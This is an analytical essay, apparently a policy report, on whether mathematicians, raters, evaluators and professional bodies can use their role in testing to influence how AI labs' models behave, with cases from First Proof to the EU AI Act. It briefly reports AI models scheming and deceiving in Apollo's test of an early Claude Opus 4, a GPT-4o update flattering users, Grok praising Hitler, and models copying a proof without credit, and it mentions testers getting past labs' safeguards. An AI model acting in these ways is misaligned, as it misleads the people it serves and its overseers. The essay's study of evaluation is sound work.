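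Access to unreleased models would have been a bigger demand. When the organisers first described the second round, one of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, said they would have to run any non-public models themselves. The final rules allowed only public models. Another organiser, Lauren Williams, said the team saw the test as a public service and felt strongly that it should cover models people can use.

That decision made the results easier to trust but less informative about frontier models. In February, the labs' internal systems solved far more problems than public ones, and the second round couldn't show whether that gap remained. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests of AI, told Castelvecchi he would have liked to see the labs' internal models tested.

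Taking part also gave OpenAI a fairly coarse measurement. A score of seven out of ten problems has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points, and narrowing that to 5 points would take about 33 rounds of the same size. OpenAI's engineers could learn something from the referees' comments, but the score was mainly useful as independent publicity, which OpenAI could get in other ways. The month before the results came out, one of its chatbots had solved an 80-year-old problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

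First Proof could impose conditions on the use of each set of problems only until it published them. Castelvecchi expected companies that hadn't taken part to try the problems privately afterwards, on their own terms. To impose conditions again, the organisers needed ten more problems and another group of referees.

### The third round

First Proof released the results of its third round on 14 October 2026. The main conditions were the same, and this time two labs took part. OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic entered Siege, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5, and published the instructions it runs on. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists three more systems, including Humanize, which uses Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

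ProofCouncil, the ETH Zurich team's harness, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. A harness called MerLean solved four, Siege solved three, and Humanize solved none. Running ProofCouncil cost $1,888, while running GPT-6 Astra cost $36.

At least one system solved each problem, even though the organisers had raised the limit on proof length from five pages in the first round to twelve in the third. They will have to keep finding harder problems if they want labs to care about the result. The next round is due in the first half of January 2027.

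### Did the test change how models behave?

One problem in the second round was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled in a 2025 paper. Several systems solved it by following Schwartz's argument, in places line by line and down to the letters that label the diagram, without crediting his paper for the argument. Mathematicians disliked this. One referee, evidently Schwartz, noted that a solution cited two older papers and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not".

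Williams said she hoped mathematicians could pressure AI companies to make their products conform to scientific ethics. This appears to be the only request about model behavior that anyone at First Proof made. But it was never a condition of entry, and no lab promised anything in return for being tested.

In the third round, referees scored attribution separately from correctness. First Proof (2026) found that frontier models cited earlier work substantially better than before, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which used Astra as its base model, produced seven solutions with adequate citations, so an outside team could improve this behavior without OpenAI's cooperation.

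The pressure from mathematicians may have helped, but there are simpler explanations. OpenAI had released a more capable model since June. Astra could also search the web during the test, which makes it easier to find papers to cite. To separate these causes, someone would need to know what OpenAI's engineers changed and why.

The third round also gave systems a reason not to guess. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a bad proof loses 1 point, and no answer scores 0. A system with probability p of being right can then expect this score from submitting a proof:

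Expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Submitting a proof is worthwhile only if p is above one half. Without the penalty, even a proof that was almost certainly wrong would be worth submitting. The actual scale also allowed partial scores between −1 and 1.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing for five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Withholding those answers fits the scoring incentive, although Anthropic may have designed Siege to be cautious anyway. The people who own a test can change its scoring rule without any lab's consent. But a harness built for a mathematics test can withhold doubtful proofs while the underlying chatbot keeps guessing at ordinary users' questions.

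### Labs as donors

First Proof gets some of its funding from the labs it tests. For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues asked for unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems they were considering. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and a grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was pending. The money paid for creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. None went to the editors or the foundation's directors.

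By October the funders also included Google.org and DARPA, the US military's research agency, alongside two philanthropic funds that had supported the previous round. Anonymous grading and published referee reports make it hard for a donor to influence the scores, but it could more easily influence the conditions by giving less if the organisers asked for something it disliked, such as access to an unreleased model. There is no sign that any lab has done this, and having several funders would make a cut easier to absorb, but a group that planned to bargain hard with labs would be safer without lab money.

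### FrontierMath's contributors

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath had much less control, because OpenAI had bought their problems before most of them knew it was involved. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI and owns them, so it could study most of the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including OpenAI's rivals.

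Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get permission until just before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. By then the contributors had handed over their problems, so it was too late for any of them to refuse to work for OpenAI or to charge it more.

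In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in an online discussion that OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Contributors had no written promise they could enforce and no way to check whether OpenAI complied.

Epoch AI did keep back the solutions to 50 of the problems, though OpenAI would still receive the questions. This lets Epoch AI compare models on problems whose answers no developer has been given. It protects the problems less than hiding the questions too would, since OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI later kept back a larger share of Tier 4, about 42% of the problems compared with 17% of the first 300.

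Complaints from contributors and researchers led to some changes. Epoch AI acknowledged that its communication should have been more systematic and transparent, and contacted the mathematicians individually. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. That gives them a chance to refuse or negotiate. The first group didn't get their problems back or gain any say in what OpenAI did with its models, and OpenAI went on to commission harder problems from Epoch AI.

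### ARC Prize's verified scores

ARC Prize can set terms because labs want its endorsement. It counts a score on its ARC-AGI tests as verified only if it ran the model itself on unpublished tasks. Its prize contest is stricter. Entries have to run offline and winners have to publish their code, which rules out models that labs offer only through their own servers. The big labs have accepted the verification terms and mostly ignored the contest.

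OpenAI also set a term when ARC Prize tested o3 in December 2024, asking it not to publish the cost of the most expensive run. ARC Prize agreed and instead disclosed that this run used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper one. The request was fairly harmless, since readers could estimate the cost from that ratio, but it shows that a test owner who wants early access to an important model may have to make concessions too.

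Verification also doesn't stop a lab from advertising a different number, as OpenAI did with its much higher score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### The raters at GlobalLogic

The contractors who grade Google's models have asked for better working conditions, with little success. At the start of 2025, GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,800 people in the US to rate, label and write material for Google's AI products. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that general raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more. They graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted training instructions, so their work combined evaluation with training.

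On 21 January, members of the Alphabet Workers Union sent colleagues a survey about pay and conditions through GlobalLogic's internal chat channels. Two weeks later, the company banned use of those channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied on a Monday morning, and the company fired Levario by 1 p.m. that day.

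The union then filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union accused GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages while allowing subjects unrelated to work. In a recording the union released, a manager encouraged staff to share memes and jokes but called money and days off unsuitable topics for the whole group.

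Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, and in April the workers published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security. GlobalLogic fired at least two more people who had been organising or had warned colleagues about threats to the union. It had also laid off hundreds of workers early in the year, and by May it had about 1,400 raters. In September it fired almost 250 people after several had complained about pay, according to AFP (2025). That sequence alone doesn't prove that the complaints caused the firings.

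The law gave the raters little practical help. President Trump had removed a member of the labour board in January, which left it without enough members to decide cases. Even a working board could only have ordered GlobalLogic to change its policy or reinstate people with back pay, since it can't impose punitive damages. Google said the raters were Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions.

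That arrangement makes it hard for raters to put pressure on Google. Fraizer notes that workers at each of the seven to ten contractors doing AI work for Google would probably have to bargain separately, and that Google could cancel the contract of any firm whose workers won. Google had already dropped Appen a year after its raters, who organised with the same union, won their rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Silva reports that Google had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen responded to the loss by cutting $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees. Google said it wanted greater efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers.

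Neither dispute is a good test of withholding evaluation data, because the reports describe complaints and organising but no stoppage. The GlobalLogic raters kept grading while they campaigned, so Google never had to manage without them. Their experience is better evidence about the risks of organising. If a lab's vendor can dismiss organisers this quickly, a group may lose its leaders before it is ready to strike.

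The raters' demands also left out how Google's models behave, although some raters knew a lot about it. Rachael Sawyer, who supported the campaign, helped train Google's AI to filter out violent and hateful material, including images of child abuse. People doing that job on insecure contracts have urgent needs of their own, and they understandably put those first. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has likewise asked for equitable pay, breaks, free association and psychological support.

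### The strike at Covalen

In January 2026, workers in Dublin went on strike at Covalen, which provides services to Meta, including AI training. They wanted Covalen to recognise their union, raise their pay, and improve leave and redundancy terms. Silva reports the strike but no settlement.

The strike put more pressure on a lab's supplier than the GlobalLogic campaign did, but the strikers directed their demands at Covalen, which doesn't decide how Meta's models behave. Covalen could have met every demand without Meta changing its AI. If the strikers had wanted a safer chatbot, Covalen would have had to ask Meta, which, like Google, can move the work elsewhere.

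### A language community's refusal

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, refused to sell its speech data and turned down outside technology companies that wanted it. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading Māori phrases for the broadcaster, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It shares data only under a licence that requires the benefits to go to Māori people.

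The refusal kept the recordings under the community's control, but it didn't stop labs from training on Māori speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. OpenAI gathered that audio from the web without needing Te Hiku's agreement.

These recordings were mainly training data, so the case bears only indirectly on evaluation. Te Hiku's speakers could still offer a reliable judgement of whether a model understands Māori properly, which web audio doesn't provide. But OpenAI released Whisper without asking for their judgement. It would give them leverage only if a buyer, such as New Zealand's government, insisted on it before using the software.

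### What each group obtained

Only the mathematicians at First Proof publicly asked for better behavior from the models, and they didn't make it a condition. Groups won terms on testing, disclosure, pay and control of their own data.

| Case | What was held back, and by whom | Terms sought on testing, pay, credit or data use | What they obtained | Terms on model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Unpublished problems and proofs, by mathematicians | Public models, run by First Proof, with published logs | OpenAI took part in June; OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Better citation urged but not required; no promise from a lab |
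| FrontierMath | Solutions to 50 of 300 problems, by Epoch AI | Openness about funding and access, sought by contributors and researchers | Disclosure, and a promise to inform future contributors | None |
| ARC Prize | Unpublished tasks, by ARC Prize | Tests run by ARC Prize | Verified scores, published alongside labs' own claims | None |
| GlobalLogic | No stoppage reported | Fairer pay and job security for raters | No agreement reported; several organisers lost their jobs | None |
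| Appen | No stoppage reported | Higher pay for raters | A rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, then the loss of Google's contract | None |
| Covalen | Labour, by striking staff | Union recognition, pay, leave and redundancy terms | No settlement reported | None |
| Te Hiku Media | Māori speech recordings, by the broadcaster | Benefits for Māori people from any use of the data | Control of its own recordings | None |

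## Could the bargaining reach a model's values and safety?

No lab promised those groups a change in behavior, but labs do change their models because of tests, often without any bargaining. Withholding a test adds to the pressure on a lab to change its model only if the lab needs the result to release or sell it. Otherwise, refusing to test the model reduces that pressure.

### How a test can change a model

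A lab's engineers can train a model to do better on a test. If it scores badly at recognising medical emergencies, for instance, they can add examples of emergencies to its training data. Without the test, they may never notice the weakness.

Test results can also affect how a lab releases a model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had dangerous abilities. Under a rule like that, missing test results are a disadvantage to the lab, since uncertainty leads to stricter protections. But Anthropic wrote the rule and has its own tests, so outsiders couldn't easily create that uncertainty by refusing to help.

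Laws and buyers can also require a test. Refusing to provide one is then real leverage, unless the law or the buyer waives the requirement when nobody will do the testing.

Finally, people can influence a lab by publishing bad results that embarrass it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes what happened when xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Users posted examples of Grok praising Hitler, and xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies.

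OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but its release process had no specific test for flattery and the other results looked good. The lack of a test helped the behavior reach the public, and OpenAI then added flattery to its release tests.

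| How the test affects the model | What refusing to provide the test does |
|---|---|
| Engineers train the model to score better | Weakens the pressure, because they have no score to improve |
| The lab's release policy depends on the result | Strengthens the pressure only if the policy treats missing evidence as a danger |
| A law requires the test | Strengthens the pressure only if the lab can't legally release the model without it |
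| A buyer requires the test | Strengthens the pressure if the buyer accepts no substitute |
| Bad results embarrass the lab | Weakens the pressure, because there are no results to publish |

### Do labs want outside safety tests?

The main objection to withholding safety tests is that a lab may be glad not to have them. A high capability score helps sell a model, while a safety test can reveal a flaw that delays its release or causes a scandal.

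Labs publish far fewer safety results than capability results. Stanford HAI checked seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, against nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety, fairness, truthfulness and similar qualities. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on the first group but only five of the 63 on the second. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two benchmarks in the second group. Baack and colleagues similarly found that none of the 231 benchmarks in developers' 2025 announcements tested safety or bias.

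Labs do work on safety despite these figures. Stanford HAI notes that they run their own safety tests and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely report the results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. The report's co-chairs say that independent testing doesn't always confirm what developers claim.

Labs also seem to be disclosing less overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. However, Stanford CRFM, which publishes the index, had changed the indicators, made several stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time, so the drop overstates how much any one lab's openness declined.

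The Federation of American Scientists slightly overstates the case in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it writes that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. Government institutes in Britain and the US also test some models, though usually by agreement with the lab. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says its members arrange outside assessment "where appropriate".

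So labs can evidently sell models without comparable outside safety scores. They may still want outside testing for other reasons, such as finding a flaw before it causes an incident. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies publicly called for outside evaluators to work inside AI labs. This suggests some demand for outside testing, but a lab that asks for evaluators voluntarily can stop asking if the evaluators want too much in return.

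### What the public loses

Withholding a safety test can also leave a flaw in the model. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of revealing a serious flaw, and the lab fixes 80% of the flaws that tests reveal. Supplying the test then has a 24% chance of leading to a fix.

Now suppose the suppliers withhold the test until the lab makes some other change, which would benefit the public as much as fixing one such flaw. If the lab agrees, the public gets the change and the test, together worth 1.24 fixes. If the lab doesn't agree, the public gets neither. Withholding the test is better on average only if the lab has more than a 19% chance of agreeing (0.24 ÷ 1.24).

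If the lab's own tests would catch half of these flaws, the outside test adds only 0.12 fixes, and refusing is worthwhile if the chance of the lab giving in is above 11%. Refusing does less harm when the lab's own tests can easily replace the outside test, but the lab is then also less likely to give in.

### Evaluators need access to the models

A lab can run a test without the person who wrote its questions, but an outside evaluator needs the lab's permission to examine an unreleased model or investigate how the lab trains and monitors its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that evaluators usually get access through an agreement with the developer. It warns that too much control over their access, notes or records can make an assessment less independent or less credible.

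The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common terms. It published a first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, which covers access to models, payments that depend on the results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the forum, followed in September. More than 200 people have signed it, according to Transluce, the non-profit that founded the forum. The letter's conditions include:

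- Labs should not own or govern the evaluation organisations, or have other significant business with them.
- Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each lab should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.

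These conditions cover how evaluators work and leave the lab to decide how its model behaves. If the twelve organisations jointly refused any work that did not meet the conditions, they would be using their leverage as evaluators to get better tests. The lab could respond by hiring less demanding evaluators, and the twelve would then lose the access they need for their research.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the forum's members are independent. The post traces their links to the AI industry through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and people who move between jobs. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy. Such links give people a reason to be lenient with a lab, but they don't prove that anyone has changed a finding.

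In a follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman writes that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop a lab from using future access to influence a current evaluation. If an evaluator publishes harsh findings, the lab might not invite them to test its next model. A code of conduct can't easily prevent this, because the lab doesn't have to threaten anyone or explain why it chose someone else.

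Public bodies can depend on others for access too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks at Kenya, which got access to models by taking part in an international exercise that tested AI agents. The public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends giving each participant its own computing power and direct access to the models for several years, on written terms.

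Money from outside the industry would also help. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. With guaranteed funding, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its income, but it would still need a law or a contract to secure access to the next model.

### Do current laws require outside tests?

A law could give evaluators more leverage by making labs need them. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It has required testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it.

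A lab that follows the code must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. But if the lab starts looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and still finds nobody suitable, it can continue without them. It only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

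Even if every qualified evaluator refused, a lab following the code would probably have to spend only about four weeks searching and give the Commission an awkward explanation. It might lose no time if it searched while still training the model. The Commission could still decide that the lab's remaining evidence was too weak, so a refusal might have some effect, but the code does not give evaluators a veto.

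The rules on who counts as a qualified evaluator also affect this leverage. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the skills and independence evaluators need. Strict requirements would make each qualified evaluator harder to replace, but would also help a lab show that it had looked for one and found nobody.

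California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers have to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A lab that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach closely and doesn't require outside evaluation either.

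These laws also cover a narrow range of behavior. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU code concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that gives slightly dishonest advice to one patient at a time would probably fall outside both. These laws therefore create more demand for tests of extreme dangers than for tests of a model's everyday values.

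That could change, since US politicians and companies made many more proposals in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same organisation warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A lab could, for example, use a favourable report from a lenient assessor as a defence after an accident. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that even the best outside assessments of AI labs lack features standard in other industries.

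Evaluators would have a veto only if a law forbade releasing a model until an independent evaluator had approved it. Lawmakers might reasonably hesitate to give a few private organisations that power, especially if those organisations could use it to ask for something unrelated to safety.

### Endorsements that depend on behavior

Professional bodies could create demand for tests without a new law. If hospitals required models to be endorsed by a college of cardiologists, the college could endorse only those that reliably told people with dangerous symptoms to get help.

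The college could publish its test results and still withhold the endorsement. Patients would learn about the model's flaws, and the lab would still need to fix them to get the endorsement. This would avoid much of the harm of withholding a safety test. The college could also make each endorsement expire when the lab releases a new version, which would give the lab a continuing reason to keep to the agreement.

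But a professional body can also be too willing to sell its endorsement. In 1997, the American Medical Association agreed to endorse Sunbeam's home health products in return for royalties, without testing them. After an outcry from its members, it backed out and paid Sunbeam $9.9 million to settle the resulting lawsuit. A college that depended on fees from AI labs would face a similar temptation, so it would do better to charge hospitals or its members.

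Hospitals can face lawsuits over bad advice, so they might insist on an endorsed model even if a cheaper or more capable one were available without an endorsement. People who use a free chatbot at home probably wouldn't insist on an endorsement.

### A shared limit on capability

Labs might create some demand for independent tests themselves by agreeing to limit how capable their models may become. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that change over time. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

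Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time:

Perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct next word)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results and can become more capable without predicting text better.

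The measure labs choose affects who would have leverage. To compare perplexity fairly, labs need text that none of their models has trained on. People publish new text every day, so a small group couldn't stop the measurement by withholding its own. If labs instead agreed on a broad set of expert tasks, as Kaplan's criticism might lead them to, they would need experts to write the tasks and grade the answers.

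Evaluators would probably have more influence over the other half of the proposal. A lab can calculate perplexity itself, but its rivals have little reason to trust its judgement that its safeguards are adequate. If the agreement required independent confirmation, evaluators could withhold it until the lab fixed a problem. However, the labs were still discussing the idea in early December, and they would write the rules for any voluntary agreement, including what happens if an evaluator refuses.

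### Influence through supplying tests

People who want safer models may do better by providing tests than by withholding them. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An outsider who combined them with another attack could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around the company's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters.

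Anthropic worked with the same two bodies. After their testers found a way past its protections on a wide range of harmful requests, Anthropic redesigned part of the system that blocks them.

These are good examples of outsiders changing a lab's product, but the labs had invited the testers and wanted the same result. Most of the fixes also concerned security and filters, which a lab can change without changing the model's values. The examples don't show that a lab would accept advice that cost it a lot of money.

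A case from May 2025 bears more directly on a model's values. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic reported that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that further training before release reduced this. But Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo. Anthropic published Apollo's opinion along with the model, which let the public read an outsider's view. This was Apollo's clearest contribution.

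Outside testers can also influence what a lab trains for by keeping a test's content secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that wants the highest possible score and an evaluator who wants the AI model to do well on every task that matters to society. The evaluator knows only some of those tasks, and the lab may know others.

Suppose an evaluator can test how a chatbot handles emergencies only in English and Spanish. If the evaluator publishes the list of languages, a lab that cares only about its score will train for those two. If the evaluator keeps the list secret, the lab may suspect that it also includes Swahili, and train for Swahili as well. The evaluator has then improved the model's behavior in a language it can't test. This works only for tasks the lab thinks might be tested.

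The effect wears off as the lab sees more of the tasks. In the model, the upper limit on the harm from this leakage rises in proportion to:

tasks revealed so far ÷ (tasks revealed so far + all the tasks that matter)

With 400 tasks that matter and eight revealed per round, this fraction is 17% after ten rounds and 50% after fifty. Revealing one task per round lowers these figures to 2% and 11%, but a score from one task is much noisier than a score from eight.

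The evaluator can counteract the leakage by looking for gaps in the test, for example through users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The lab's priorities kept drifting away from society's when the evaluator made no corrections, but with corrections the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the test, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

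This is a reason to hide the questions but still run the test, because an evaluator who refuses to test the model gives the lab no score to train for. The theory assumes that the lab wants a good score, so it applies better to capability tests than to safety tests that a lab can ignore. It also requires many new tests, and Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

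Weval, a site run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, lets anyone write a test by listing prompts and describing what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. AI judges score several labs' models on the test, and the site publishes the results. A group of midwives could use it to show that a chatbot gave unsafe advice in their language, without waiting for a lab to ask.

Publishing the test gives up control of it, because labs can then train on it, but the midwives may want them to. If a lab trains on good descriptions of safe advice and its model then gives safer advice to real mothers, the midwives have succeeded, even though their test no longer measures the model fairly. They would need new questions to find out whether the advice had improved. They also can't make a lab pay attention to their results, and no lab appears to have publicly credited a Weval test for a change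 in its model.

### Whose values would the bargaining serve?

If a group did win influence over how a model behaves, it might not want what the public wants. The people with the most leverage are the hardest to replace, and they are usually specialists. Cardiologists, for example, might ask a lab to make its chatbot refer every question about heart medicine to a doctor. That could protect some patients and bring cardiologists more work, but it would leave people who can't afford a doctor with less help.

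Vendors and benchmark owners have their own interests too. Mercor depends on makers of foundation models for most of its revenue, so it has little reason to push them toward behavior they dislike. A benchmark's owner may care most about getting labs to use it.

In *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Branford and Kraft apply the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of powerlessness, which she described as one form of oppression, to people who take part in evaluation but have no say over its terms. Data labelers have to follow their clients' criteria, so their labels tend to reflect the clients' judgement. Users see scores they can't check or challenge. Researchers can publish their own benchmarks, but the popular ones come from a few wealthy, mostly Western institutions.

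Branford and Kraft also cite critics who call open voting sites such as Arena falsely "democratic". Users can vote, but they can't debate what makes an answer good or decide how companies use their votes. Labs can use the votes to improve their products, so critics see the users as unpaid workers.

Branford and Kraft want communities to run their own evaluations and keep the benefits. They also want regulators to provide places where people with different views can argue over what an AI system should do. They consider the injustices they find in benchmarking avoidable because powerful labs could change the system. Their argument is mainly philosophical, and they don't explain how a community should settle its own disagreements or get a lab to accept the outcome. But they identify a weakness in evaluation leverage, since a strike by experts could move some power from labs to professions without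 giving users any more.

Vincent, who supports organising experts into data guilds, has warned that they could become cartels or use credentials to shut people out. A guild has an incentive to limit its membership because scarcity makes its work valuable. If only 200 people may certify a medical model, they can demand more than a group of 20,000 could, but they are also less likely to include a rural nurse or a recent patient. A guild could reserve seats for patients, publish its demands before negotiating and let outsiders object. These steps would make it more representative, though probably slower and less united in a dispute.

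Labs can also ask the public directly. In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from different countries judge how a model should respond to questions that involve values, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some parts of the document to match and left others as they were. The participants were closer to a cross-section of the public than a guild of specialists would be. But they had no leverage, because OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt and could easily have replaced them if they had refused to take part.
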